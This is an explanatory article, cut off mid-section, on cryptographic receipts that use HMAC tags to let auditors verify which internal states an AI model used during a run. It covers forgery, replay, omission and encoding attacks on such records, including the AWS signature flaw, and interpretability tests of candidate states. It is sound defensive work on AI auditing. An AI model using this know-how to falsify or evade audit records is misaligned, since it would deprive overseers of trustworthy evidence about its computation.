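# Cryptographic receipts for auditing an AI system's execution trace

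## What an execution receipt is and what it is built from

An execution receipt is a small record of an internal state that an AI system used while computing, together with an authentication tag, a short cryptographic value that lets someone else check the record later. Trusted instrumentation attached to the system writes one receipt for each event it observes. A run is one execution of the system on one input, and its execution trace is the ordered list of events recorded during that run. The method comes almost entirely from computer security, where engineers have protected log files in a similar way since the late 1990s. Recording steps inside a neural network, instead of logins or payments, is the newer part.

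Receipts address the problem that two runs can return the same answer after passing through different internal states, so nobody can tell from the answer which states occurred. In *Towards Computational Provenance*, Belay (2026) built a small arithmetic model that, given the prompt (1, 1, 2, 1), returns 5 whether an internal value called z₂ is 4 or 12. Asking a system to explain itself does not resolve this, because a written chain of reasoning is more generated text and, as Belay notes, may omit influences or compress several operations into a simpler account. Interpretability tools give more direct evidence by reading a network's activations, but one researcher's reading does not assure a second party that the state came from the run in question. A receipt provides that assurance, as long as whoever wrote it was honest and kept the key secret.

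### The parties and what each can do

The security of a receipt depends on who can read, change and know what.

| Role | Can read | Can change | Holds the secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder: the trusted instrumentation that observes states and writes receipts | Internal states, at the points where the system uses them | Receipts, until they leave its hands | Yes |
| Storage or channel: whatever holds or carries the receipts afterwards | Every receipt that passes through | Every receipt that passes through | No |
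| Verifier: the party or program that checks the receipts and returns a verdict | The package, meaning all the receipts submitted for one run | Only its own verdict | Yes, if it checks keyed tags |
| Adversary: anyone who wants the verifier to accept a false account | Everything in the storage or channel, including old receipts | The same: they can edit, copy, delete, rearrange and insert | No |

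The adversary may be an insider, such as a company that runs the model and wants a clean audit, or an employee with the right password. Both can write to the company's disks. A prudent designer also assumes that the adversary knows the record format and every algorithm in use, which leaves the key as the only secret. A tag lets the verifier detect changes to a record but doesn't conceal its contents, so a designer who wants confidentiality has to add encryption.

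Belay assumes that the instrumentation, the verifier and the keys all remain trustworthy. No tag can protect against a recorder that writes false records, because the recorder would give those records valid tags.

### Hashes, keyed tags and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a widely used example, produces a 256-bit digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, or to work back from a digest to an input that produces it. The function uses no secret, so anyone can compute it.

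Because of that last property, a plain hash stored beside a record does not authenticate the record. Suppose the recorder writes "z₂ = 4" and stores its hash alongside. An adversary can change the 4 to 12, hash the edited record and overwrite the old hash. The verifier then hashes the record and finds a match, which shows only that the record and the stored hash agree. The hash would still detect a disk error. It would also detect the edit if the verifier had obtained the original hash through a channel the adversary cannot write to, but then the security comes from that channel.

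A keyed tag, usually called a message authentication code (MAC), removes the weakness by using a secret key K that the recorder and the verifier share. The recorder computes a tag T from K and the record M, and stores it with M. The verifier recomputes the tag from its own copy of K and the M it receives, then compares the result with T. An adversary who changes M needs a matching new tag, which they cannot feasibly compute without K.

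A digital signature uses two keys. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make new ones. With a keyed tag, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A valid tag convinces the verifier, who knows they did not make it themselves. It proves much less to a court or a regulator, who cannot rule out that the verifier invented the record. *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the assurance from a keyed tag as "not transferable to third parties". Belay used keyed tags and did not evaluate public verification.

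### The HMAC construction

Making a keyed tag by putting the key in front of the record and hashing the two together once, H(K ‖ M), where ‖ means joining end to end, is unsafe with SHA-256 and some other common hash functions. These functions split the input into blocks (512 bits each in SHA-256) and process them in order, updating an internal state after each one. The digest is the final state, so anyone who has it can resume the computation where the recorder stopped.

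An adversary can exploit this with a length-extension attack. They take a genuine record and its tag, load the tag into the hash function as its starting state, and feed in extra text. The output is the correct tag for a longer record, made up of the old record, the padding that the function adds to the end of every input, and the new text. The adversary doesn't need to know the key, only its length, which they can find by trying a few values. If the verifier's software lets a later field override an earlier one, appending "z₂ = 12" to a record that contains "z₂ = 4" changes the state that the verifier reads.

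SHA-3 resists length extension because of its different internal design, and SHA-512/256 resists it because it outputs only part of its final state. Putting the key last, H(M ‖ K), also avoids length extension, but an adversary who finds two records with the same plain hash then has two records with the same tag.

HMAC is the standard solution. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, specified it for use on the Internet, and it hashes twice:

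T = H( (K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M ) )

Here K₀ is the key adjusted to the length of one block, and ⊕ is the exclusive-or operation, which flips each bit of K₀ wherever the other string has a 1. The inner pad, ipad, is the byte 36 (in hexadecimal) repeated to fill a block, and the outer pad, opad, is the byte 5C repeated in the same way. The two pads turn one secret into two different key blocks. With SHA-256 and a 256-bit key, the recorder proceeds as follows:

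1. It appends 256 zero bits to the key, which gives the 512-bit block K₀. (A key longer than a block goes through the hash function first.)
2. It combines K₀ with ipad, attaches the record and hashes the whole. The result is a 256-bit inner digest.
3. It combines K₀ with opad, attaches the inner digest and hashes again. The result is the tag.

The outer hash prevents length-extension attacks. To extend the record, an adversary would need the inner digest, which the recorder never outputs. The adversary can still extend the tag, but the result is a hash of the outer key block, the inner digest and some further text. The verifier never computes such a hash, because it always gives the outer hash exactly one key block and one digest.

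The HMAC formula has not changed since 1997. NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008) is the US federal standard for it. In 2025, NIST asked for comments on a plan to withdraw that document and move its content into the publication that Sönmez Turan and Brandão drafted.

### Forgery and guessing

Cryptographers define the security of a keyed tag with a game. Someone draws a key at random and keeps it secret. The adversary may request tags on messages of their choice, picking each one after seeing the earlier tags, and must finally present a message with a valid tag. They win if the key holder never tagged that message, and such a pair of message and tag is called a forgery. The scheme is secure if no adversary with feasible computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. This definition is strict because the forged message need not be useful or even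 meaningful. Letting the adversary choose messages fits AI systems fairly well, because someone who can send prompts to a model can influence which states occur, and hence which records the recorder tags.

HMAC meets this standard if the step that the hash function repeats for each block behaves like a random function to anyone without the key. On that assumption, Sönmez Turan and Brandão put the security of HMAC with SHA-256 against forgery at 128 bits, meaning that a forgery would take on the order of 2¹²⁸ hash steps. The strongest attack known to Krawczyk and colleagues in 1997 required the tags of about 2⁶⁴ messages under a single key, even with MD5, an older and weaker hash function. They estimated that collecting those tags would take 250,000 years on a continuous one-gigabit link.

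Krawczyk and colleagues also remark that if an authentication scheme is broken in the future, information authenticated in the past would not be harmed. This is true of a message that the receiver checked on arrival. But a receipt may sit in storage for years before an auditor checks it, and if the scheme is broken before then, the receipt would lose its value as evidence.

An adversary can try to guess a valid tag under any scheme. If the tag has t bits and the adversary makes q different guesses, the chance that one of them is right is about q/2ᵗ. A million guesses have about a 0.02% chance of success against a 32-bit tag and about a 3 in 10³³ chance against a 128-bit tag. Without the key, the adversary can check a guess only by submitting it to the verifier, which can count failures and retire the key.

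Sönmez Turan and Brandão therefore require applications that shorten their tags to limit the number of failed checks per key. In their example, with 64-bit tags and a tolerated forgery probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ (roughly one in a trillion), the limit is 2²⁴ failures, or nearly 17 million. They set a minimum of 32 bits and call for careful risk analysis of tags shorter than 64 bits. Krawczyk and colleagues earlier recommended at least 80 bits, and at least half the length of the hash output. A full SHA-256 tag takes only 32 bytes, so a designer of receipts seldom has much reason to shorten it.

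### Four manipulations

An adversary with control of the storage can attack a package in four ways:

- Alteration: they change the contents of a record, for instance z₂ from 4 to 12, or make up a record that the recorder never wrote.
- Replay: they present a genuine old record as evidence about a different event or run.
- Reordering: they present genuine records in an order other than the one in which the events occurred.
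- Omission: they remove records, so that the package arrives with some missing. Removing the last records of a trace, so that the rest still looks complete, is truncation.

A tag on each record protects only against alteration. It doesn't prevent replay, because forgery means producing a valid tag for a message the key holder never tagged, and the key holder did tag the replayed record. Suppose the recorder tags a record containing only "z₂ = 4" on Monday, and the model uses z₂ = 12 on Tuesday. The adversary discards Tuesday's receipt and submits Monday's instead. The verifier recomputes the tag and finds it correct because the record is unchanged.

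Reordering works for the same reason if the records don't indicate their position. If a record is missing, the verifier has no tag to check. To detect these manipulations, the recorder has to compute the tag over more than the state itself, and the verifier has to know what a complete package contains. Belay tested a receipt system against all four manipulations, along with mismatched records.

### Origins in secure audit logs

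Schneier and Kelsey worked out much of this arrangement for ordinary log files in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), and published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. Their examples include an electronic wallet that a bank inspects from time to time, a system that logs people entering and leaving a secured area, and a digital camera whose pictures must remain credible after someone has reverse-engineered the camera. In each case, a machine that an attacker might capture keeps the log and has only occasional contact with a trusted machine. Every entry carries a keyed tag computed over a running hash of the log so far, and the machine replaces its key after each entry.

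Schneier and Kelsey wrote that no security measure can protect log entries made after an attacker takes control of the logging machine, because the attacker can make it write anything. They also noted that cryptography cannot prevent anyone from deleting a file. That requires hardware, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cryptography can guarantee only that the trusted machine will detect the deletion, and only if the logging machine eventually contacts it.

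Belay assumes that the recorder is always honest and that only its records can be attacked, whereas Schneier and Kelsey designed their logs for the case where an attacker takes over the machine that writes the entries. Receipts are also harder to design in one respect, because a neural network computes many internal values on the way to an answer and the designer has to choose which ones to record, while the events worth logging at a door or in a wallet are fairly obvious.

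## Choosing the internal state and recording it where it is used

A recorder can put a valid tag on any number it reads, including one that made no difference to the run. A neural network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, hold a lot of information that the network never uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a value from activations. In one test condition, the probe recovered the correct answer from the final layer in 73.9% of the trials where the language model answered incorrectly. A recorder attached to that probe would have written receipts for the correct value in runs where the model acted on a different one. The tags would verify, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had used the correct value.

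The designer has to experiment on the model to find a state that affects later computation. They also have to place the recorder where the next step reads that state.

### Belay's arithmetic model

Belay avoided the search for such a state by building a model that cannot work without one. The input is four whole numbers, a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15, and the model learns to compute:

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

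z₃ = (5·z₂ + d) mod 16

y = z₃ mod 8

Here "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16, and y is the answer. One part of the network takes a, b and c and produces z₂. The next part receives only z₂ and d and produces z₃, and the final layer receives only z₃.

Both states are discrete. The network scores the 16 possible values and passes on only the highest-scoring one, so the relative sizes of the scores can't leak further information. The state can also be recorded as an exact whole number, which is rarely possible in real language models.

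Belay chose the constants so that two different states always lead to the same answer. Adding 8 to z₂ adds 40 to 5·z₂, and 40 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 16, so z₃ also shifts by 8. The last step takes the remainder after division by 8, which removes the shift. For the prompt mentioned earlier, (1, 1, 2, 1), the two runs go as follows:

| Run | z₂ | z₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | (1 + 1 + 2) mod 16 = 4 | (5·4 + 1) mod 16 = 5 | 5 mod 8 = 5 |
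| z₂ replaced by 12 | 12 | (5·12 + 1) mod 16 = 13 | 13 mod 8 = 5 |

Belay built the model in two forms. One is a feed-forward network with 12,648 adjustable parameters, in which data passes once through a few plain layers. The other uses two small transformers, the architecture behind large language models, with 546,088 parameters in total. The transformers share no parameters, and only the chosen value of z₂ passes between them.

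### The point of observation

In the run with the replaced state, the first part of the network still computes 4 from the prompt, but 12 replaces it before the next part reads the state. A recorder at the output of the first part would write "z₂ = 4" in both runs, even though the rest of the model used 12 in the run with the replacement. Belay's instrumentation reads each state at the point of use, so it records 12.

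In an ordinary system, a value can change between production and use even if no experimenter alters it. Software may round it, a cache may supply an older copy, or an intruder may overwrite it. A recorder at the point of use captures the value after any such changes. Ideally, the recorder and the next step use the same read of memory, because the value could change between two separate reads.

A value stated in the model's own output is even weaker evidence. Belay's system also generates short sentences with each answer, some containing numbers labelled z₁, z₂ and z₃. In one published pair of runs, the text gives z₂ as 4 both times, while the receipts show 2 in one run and 10 in the other. Belay fixed the printed numbers to keep the content of the text constant, so the mismatch isn't evidence that models misreport their states, but it does show how easily a fluent sentence can name a state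 that never occurred.

Rerunning the model when a question comes up, instead of keeping a record, can fail even when nobody has tampered with anything. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small component called a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by having it answer 2,048 mathematics problems and then passing the same text through the same model in the software used for training. About 10% of the routers chose different experts the second time, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

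The cause is rounding. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two experts are almost tied, that difference decides which one the router picks. Ma and colleagues compared two software packages, but they note that results also vary within a single package, for example when the number of requests processed together changes.

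Their remedy was to record the choices as the model made them and reuse the record in training, which slowed training by only 3.45%. Other developers have adopted the method. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes text-generation software that writes the expert chosen for each token and layer to a shared memory buffer as it runs. These engineers wanted stable training and did not need tags, but their software already observes what a recorder would have to observe.

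### Testing whether the model uses the state

Belay's wiring leaves no path that bypasses z₂, but a network could still have learned to respond to z₂ incorrectly. Each model first had to produce the right z₂, z₃ and answer on 4,096 prompts not seen in training, out of 65,536 possible prompts. Belay then intervened on the states and compared the results with the arithmetic.

| Test | Change to the run | Predicted result |
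|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving | Add 8 to z₂ (mod 16) | z₃ shifts by 8 and the answer stays the same |
| Answer-changing | Give z₂ a value that leads to another answer | The model gives that other answer |
| Same-state | Replace z₂ with the value it already has | The answer stays the same |
| Wrong-state | Put a wrong state in place of z₂ | Later values change to match |
| Sham | Go through the procedure without a real change | The answer stays the same |
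| Direct z₃ | Set z₃ itself | The answer follows the new z₃ |

The same-state and sham controls rule out the possibility that intervening itself disturbs the model. After every replacement of z₂, the network computed z₃ itself. Belay ran 28,672 causal cases on each model, or seven for every test prompt. All five feed-forward models and all three transformers, each trained from different random starting values, passed. One more model of each kind, which Belay set aside for testing the complete system, also passed.

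This is about as strong as evidence of causation gets in a neural network, although Belay made it easier to obtain by training the models on the correct values of z₂ and z₃ as well as the answers. However, the answer depends only on the remainder of z₂ after division by 8, which is the same for 4 and 12, so the difference that the receipt reveals changes z₃ but not the answer. In a real system, an auditor would care about such a difference mainly if a later step used it.

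### Models trained only on answers

Belay also tested whether a transformer would form these states without being taught them. It trained three four-layer transformers, each with 540,808 parameters, on the final answers alone. All three reached 100% accuracy on new prompts. Belay then trained linear probes on one model's activations at 20 sites (five token positions after each of the four layers). The probes were trained on 6,144 examples and tested on 3,072 others.

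| What the probe had to recover | Best accuracy at any site | Chance | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state z₂ (16 values) | 23.80% | 6.25% | 70% |
| z₂ mod 8 (8 values) | 45.54% | 12.5% | 90% |
| Which of two states with the same answer, such as 4 or 12 | 50.39% | 50% | 75% |

No site qualified. Belay therefore stopped before trying any interventions and left the other two models unexamined.

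The task explains the last row. Because 16 is a multiple of 8, the answer is (5(a + b + c) + d) mod 8, and a model can always get it right without working out whether z₂ is 4 or 12. Training on answers therefore did not reward the network for keeping that distinction. The first row then follows from the other two. A probe that got z₂ mod 8 right 45.54% of the time and guessed between the two remaining values would identify the full state in about 22.8% of cases, close to the 23.80% that Belay measured.

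The middle row is more surprising, since the answer does depend on z₂ mod 8. The network may combine all four inputs at once and never form the sum a + b + c separately. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) recounts that networks trained on this kind of arithmetic tend to represent numbers as positions on a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) found signs that a transformer trained on sums modulo 23 could add three numbers at once in this way. Belay didn't test whether the answer-only model does the same.

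The result covers one model, 20 sites and one type of probe. Belay points out that the information may be spread across several places or stored in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Accuracy was well above chance in the first two rows, which suggests that some of the information was there.

Using probes to decide where to intervene can also miss states that affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from some activations, yet replacing those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from activations that no longer affected the answer. Belay's experiment therefore shows that a model can be right every time without having an obvious state to record, but it doesn't show that the answer-only model lacks a usable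 state.

### Candidate states in a large language model

The easiest states to record in a large language model are the expert choices described above. They are discrete, software already exposes them, and the model certainly uses them, because they determine which parameters process each token. But an auditor who learns that expert 7 handled a token, and not expert 12, learns very little unless someone knows what those experts do. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes its own version of the replay method, notes that models without experts have no such choices to record. Ma and colleagues also reuse cached choices when a prompt begins with text that the system has already processed, so a receipt would have to make clear that the router chose those experts during an earlier run.

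For states that people can interpret, such as a number or a belief, researchers rely mainly on interchange interventions. They run the model on two inputs, copy the suspected state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as predicted. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of carrying a one in addition. If a model adding 17 and 25 receives the "no carry" state from a run on 30 and 47, it should answer 32 instead of 42. Usually no single neuron holds the state, so a method called distributed alignment search learns which combination of activations to swap.

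The success rate depends heavily on the state. In a simple multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues swapped the position of the correct option with 91% to 100% success at the best layer of each of three models. For the carry, the best result was 65% in Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 2B was at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not contain a carry variable at all. A follow-up competition improved the scores on other tasks, but the best score for the carry was still 65%, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that two kinds of intervention on activations also failed to control the carry, and cautions that such failures do not prove the information is absent.

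A successful swap can also mislead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that a sufficiently flexible method for locating a state can match almost any network to any algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) then showed that a little extra flexibility is enough to produce misleading results. It reexamined the carry in Llama 3.1 8B with a search method only slightly more flexible than the standard one, and found a two-dimensional state that controlled the tens digit as a carry should. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

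The model could evidently add without this "carry". The search had combined two unrelated directions in the activations, one along which sums with and without a carry differ, and another that pushes the answer up or down by ten. A receipt for this state would accurately track whether the sum needed a carry, but it would suggest a computation that the model doesn't normally perform. A designer should therefore also remove a candidate state and check whether the model's performance suffers. Even that test isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

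The best recent candidate is the number that a model is about to write. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B as it added and subtracted numbers up to 99, presented as text or images. They found that sets of 22 dimensions, out of 3,840, held the result near the end of the network. Swapping in the values of these dimensions from another run made the model write that run's number in 69% to 86% of cases. Nine of the dimensions feed the choice of the next digit, and removing those nine destroyed the model's ability to write it. This state therefore passes the test that the carry failed.

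The model holds the other 13 dimensions for one more step before using them. Changing them barely affects the digit it is writing, but when two results share their first digit, swapping these dimensions changes the second digit to match the other number in 77.6% of cases. A test that checks only the current digit would miss most of their effect. The location of the state also varies with the input. When Juan and colleagues applied the dimensions they had found for text to images, or the reverse, they recovered only 53% of the effect for the same operation. A recorder set up on typed sums could therefore misread the state when the same sum is given as an image.

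Auditors would probably most like to record whether a model represents its own statement as true, but the evidence here is thinner. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into features, which are activation patterns identified by a separate trained network. They ranked the features by how much they contributed to the probe, and again by how strongly the model's own true-or-false answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. A receipt for the probe's overall reading would combine the shared features with those that mattered only to the probe. The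 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that later layers may never use the information that a probe, of any kind, can read.

Auditors can currently learn little from the states that are certain to affect the computation, and more informative states fail intervention tests in a sizeable share of cases. A designer who records one of these more informative states should publish its test results with the receipts, because the tag covers only the recorded value, not the claim that the model used it. For pretrained language models, Belay proposes constructing suitable states within the activations instead of assuming that they already exist.

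## Writing the record and computing its tag

The recorder has to turn each observation into a record that someone who knows nothing else about the run can understand months later. A value such as 4 is useless as evidence on its own, so the record also has to name the model, the run and the state. The tag has to cover all of this information, because an adversary can change anything the tag doesn't cover without the verifier noticing.

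### The fields of a receipt

Belay's receipts contain the recorded state, an HMAC, and fields that identify the model and its checkpoint (the saved set of parameters in use). They also let the verifier check which run a state belongs to and the order in which the states occurred. The table shows a receipt that does all of this for the natural run of the arithmetic model.

| Field | Example | What an adversary could do if the tag did not cover it |
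|---|---|---|
| Format version | 1 | Have the verifier read the same bytes under another version's rules |
| Model and model checkpoint | Feed-forward model, training step 5,000 | Present the receipt as evidence about a different model |
| Run identifier | 7f3a90c2 | Attach the receipt to another run |
| Event name | z₂, as read by the next step | Present the value as that of another state |
| Position | 1 | Move the receipt to another place in the trace |
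| State | 4 | Change the value |
| Tag | 32 bytes | Not applicable, since a tag cannot cover itself |

The tag needs to cover the format version, because the version determines how the other fields are read. Suppose version 1 lists the position before the state and version 2 reverses them. If the tag didn't cover the version number, someone could change it from 1 to 2 and turn "position 1, state 4" into "position 4, state 1" without invalidating the tag.

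The event name should include the point of observation, because a receipt named only "z₂" could correctly contain either 4 or 12 in the run with the replaced state.

A hash of a model's parameters identifies it better than a name does, because a company can put new parameters under an old name. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, require a cloud provider to publish a hash of its base model before agreeing to any contract for further training, so that the provider cannot later substitute another model. Dhekne (2026) measured 3.3 seconds to hash a 1 GiB file with *Modelstamp*, a tool that checks saved models before software loads them. At that speed, hashing a model with 8 billion two-byte parameters would take about 50 seconds, so the recorder should compute the hash once, when the system loads the model, and copy the 32-byte result into every receipt.

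A field can also fall outside the tag by accident. *Dos and Don'ts of Client Authentication on the Web* (Fu, Sit et al., 2001) reports that the *Wall Street Journal*'s website computed login tokens by appending a secret to the username and passing both to a function that read only the first eight characters. Any two usernames with the same first eight characters got the same token, and if a username had eight or more characters, the secret had no effect on the token. HMAC has no such cutoff, but a recorder that trims long event names before tagging them would leave the trimmed characters out of the tag.

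### Joining the fields without ambiguity

HMAC takes a single string of bytes, so the recorder has to join the fields before it computes the tag. If it writes them one after another with nothing to mark the boundaries, two different records can produce the same string. Step 1 with value 12 becomes "112", and so does step 11 with value 2. An adversary can take a genuine receipt for the first record, move the boundary between the fields, and present it as a receipt for the second, and the tag will still be correct because HMAC receives the same input.

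Fu and colleagues warned in 2001 that joining fields without separators can make different inputs identical. For example, "usernameaccess" could come from "username" and "access" or from "user" and "nameaccess". Amazon still made this mistake in the system that customers used to authenticate requests to several of its cloud services. Percival (2008) explained in *AWS signature version 1 is insecure* that the customer's software sorted the names and values in a request, joined them without separators and computed an HMAC over the result. The requests "foo=bar" and "foob=ar" therefore had the same tag.

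Percival showed how to use this to take over a document. Suppose a website keeps documents in Amazon's database and lets visitors add tags to them, in the everyday sense of keywords:

1. The attacker asks the website to add a long keyword. It starts with "foo" and continues with the names and values of three further parameters, run together, which would make "Dr.Evil" the document's owner.
2. The website treats all of this as one keyword and sends Amazon a request with a valid HMAC.
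3. The attacker intercepts the request and copies the HMAC.
4. The attacker sends a new request in which equals signs and ampersands split the keyword into "foo" and the three parameters.
5. Amazon's software removes the separators, computes the same HMAC and accepts the change of owner.

The attacker never learned the key or broke HMAC, but had to read the website's traffic, so an encrypted connection would have stopped the attack. Percival reported the flaw in May 2008, and Amazon released a new version in December. According to *Enigma rotors* (2008), the new version includes the equals signs and ampersands in the string that the customer authenticates, and early drafts of OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access to accounts, had a similar flaw.

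An AI system has the same vulnerability, because someone who chooses the prompt can get the recorder to tag a record whose bytes can also be read as a different record.

### Choosing an encoding

A safe encoding must never produce the same bytes for two different records, or one tag will be valid for both. It must also produce the same bytes every time it encodes a given record, or the verifier may compute a different tag and reject genuine evidence.

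A separator character meets the first condition only if it cannot occur inside a field, as Fu and colleagues pointed out. Writing each field's length before it removes that restriction, and cendyne.dev's *Do not recommend* (2022) advises doing so when joined values come from an untrusted source. Step 1 with value 12 becomes "1:12:12", which a program reads as a one-character field containing 1, then a two-character field containing 12. Step 11 with value 2 becomes "2:111:2". The recorder and the verifier must still agree on the order and format of the fields, since "4" and "04" would give different tags.

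JSON, a common text format, keeps fields apart by labeling each value with a name, as in {"step":1,"value":12}, but programs may order the fields differently or add spaces. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a single form in which the names are sorted, the spaces between items are removed and each number is written in one prescribed way. It also forbids duplicate names. Without this rule, one program might read {"z2":4,"z2":12} as 4 and another as 12.

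This scheme treats all numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which cannot represent every large whole number. The run identifiers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would both become the first number, so one tag would again fit two records. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. They also write both zero and minus zero as "0", and require the program to stop with an error if it encounters infinity or "not a number", the results that computers give for overflows and undefined operations. A faulty model can produce these values, and an auditor might particularly want a record of them.

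Binary formats handle these cases more easily. CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation) resembles JSON but stores compact bytes that state the type and length of each item. In ordinary CBOR, the number 4 can take one byte or several, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft *On Deterministic Encoding* (2024) notes that the encoding program is generally free to choose. Bormann (2025), in *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)*, documents rules that allow only one encoding for each value. The IETF draft *CBOR::Core* (2025) treats whole numbers and floating-point numbers as distinct types and, unlike canonical JSON, gives infinity and "not a number" a fixed form.

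| Encoding | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length prefixes | Few rules | The two sides may write a field differently |
| Canonical JSON | People can read it | Large whole numbers can merge, and some values cause an error |
| Deterministic CBOR | It keeps number types distinct and stores raw bytes | The two sides may follow different sets of rules |

Length prefixes are probably enough for a receipt with a few fixed fields. Modelstamp's records have many more fields, and Dhekne chose JSON with sorted names and compact spacing for them. The tagged bytes also include the name of the tagging algorithm and the key's identifier.

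The recorder can reduce the risk of false rejections by storing the exact bytes that it tagged, so that the verifier can check the tag without rebuilding those bytes from the separate fields. Rundgren and colleagues recall that people often struggled to validate signatures on XML, an older text format, because programs interpreted its intricate rules differently. Testing with an independently written program also helps. Percival wrote one from Amazon's new documentation and exposed an ambiguity in the documentation.

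### Labels for different types of message

Even with a good encoding, two types of message with the same layout can contain the same bytes. Suppose that each receipt, in a simplified format, contains the run identifier, the position and the state. Suppose the recorder also tags a closing message at the end of each run, which contains the run identifier, the number of events and the answer. In the natural run of Belay's model, the receipt for z₃ has position 2 and state 5. A closing message for a run with two events and the answer 5 would contain the same bytes.

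An adversary could therefore submit the z₃ receipt as a closing message. If the run had continued to a third event, they could drop that event's receipt, and the run would appear to end after two events.

The remedy is to begin every message with a label, such as "receipt" or "closing message", and compute the tag over the label as well. Every type of message needs a label because an unlabeled message might happen to begin with the same bytes as a labeled one. The verifier must check for the label it expects. The label should also name the system, in case other software uses the same key. Using a separate key for each purpose gives further protection, and Fu and colleagues warn that using one key for several purposes can weaken all of them.

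### Shortening tags and digests

Cutting a tag from 32 bytes to 16 saves 16 MB per million receipts, and cutting it to 8 saves 24 MB. Shorter tags require the stricter limit on failed checks described earlier.

Shortening a digest is more dangerous than shortening a tag by the same amount. A plain digest involves no key, so an adversary can test as many candidates as their computers allow without submitting any to the verifier. An adversary who had collected a million genuine 64-bit digests would expect to match one after about 18 trillion attempts, which is within reach of ordinary hardware. The matched digest's tag would then verify for a state that never occurred, because the tag covers only the digest. A receipt that contains a digest should keep all 32 bytes.

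### Recording large states

Belay's states fit in half a byte, but the activations of a large language model are much bigger. A model that represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers produces 16,384 bytes per layer per token. A run of 1,000 tokens through 80 layers produces 16,384 × 80 × 1,000 bytes, or about 1.3 GB. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculated that recording only the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens would take 6.7 terabytes.

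The recorder can instead hash the tensor (the array of numbers that makes up the state) and put the 32-byte digest in the receipt. One digest for each token at each layer reduces the 1.3 GB to 2.56 MB. One digest per layer, covering all 1,000 tokens, reduces it to 2,560 bytes, but checking one token then requires the whole layer's tensor.

A digest lets the verifier confirm that a tensor is the original, but nobody can rebuild the tensor from it, so someone has to keep the tensor. They need not be trustworthy, because the verifier can use the digest to detect any change. If the tensor is gone, the receipt shows only that the recorder once received a state with that digest.

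Hashing large tensors in sequence can slow the model down. At the speed that Dhekne measured, 1.3 GB would take about four seconds. Jin and colleagues split the work across a graphics processor (GPU) in AFTUNE, their system for auditing cloud providers that train and run models for clients:

1. The system lays the tensor out as one long list of numbers and cuts the list into m chunks of equal size, apart from a possibly shorter last one.
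2. The GPU hashes all the chunks at the same time, which gives the chunk hashes h₀, h₁ and so on.
3. The main processor joins the chunk hashes in order and hashes the result.

The digest of a tensor X is therefore:

H(X) = H( h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁ )

For one layer and 1,000 tokens, the list has 8,192,000 numbers. With chunks of 4,096 numbers, the GPU computes 2,000 chunk hashes, and the main processor hashes only 64,000 bytes instead of 16 million. Changing any number changes its chunk hash and therefore the digest. Swapping two different chunks also changes the digest.

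This formula covers a tensor's numbers and their order but not its shape or number format. A table with two rows and three columns has the same digest as one with three rows and two columns if the numbers appear in the same order. The two bytes 3F 80 (in hexadecimal) mean 1.0 in bfloat16, a format common in AI, and 1.875 in the standard 16-bit format. The omission matters less in AFTUNE, where the checker reruns a known part of the model and can tell what shape to expect. A receipt that has to stand alone should include the shape, number format, byte order and chunk size among its tagged fields. The chunk size is needed because changing it changes the digest of the same tensor. Jin and colleagues used 4,096 for one language model and 3,072 for another.

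### What recording costs

AFTUNE also saves work by grouping neighboring layers into blocks and hashing only the activations that pass between blocks, since a checker can recompute everything inside a block from the activations that enter it. Jin and colleagues measured the effect on requests to two language models, storing the activations themselves at every fourth boundary.

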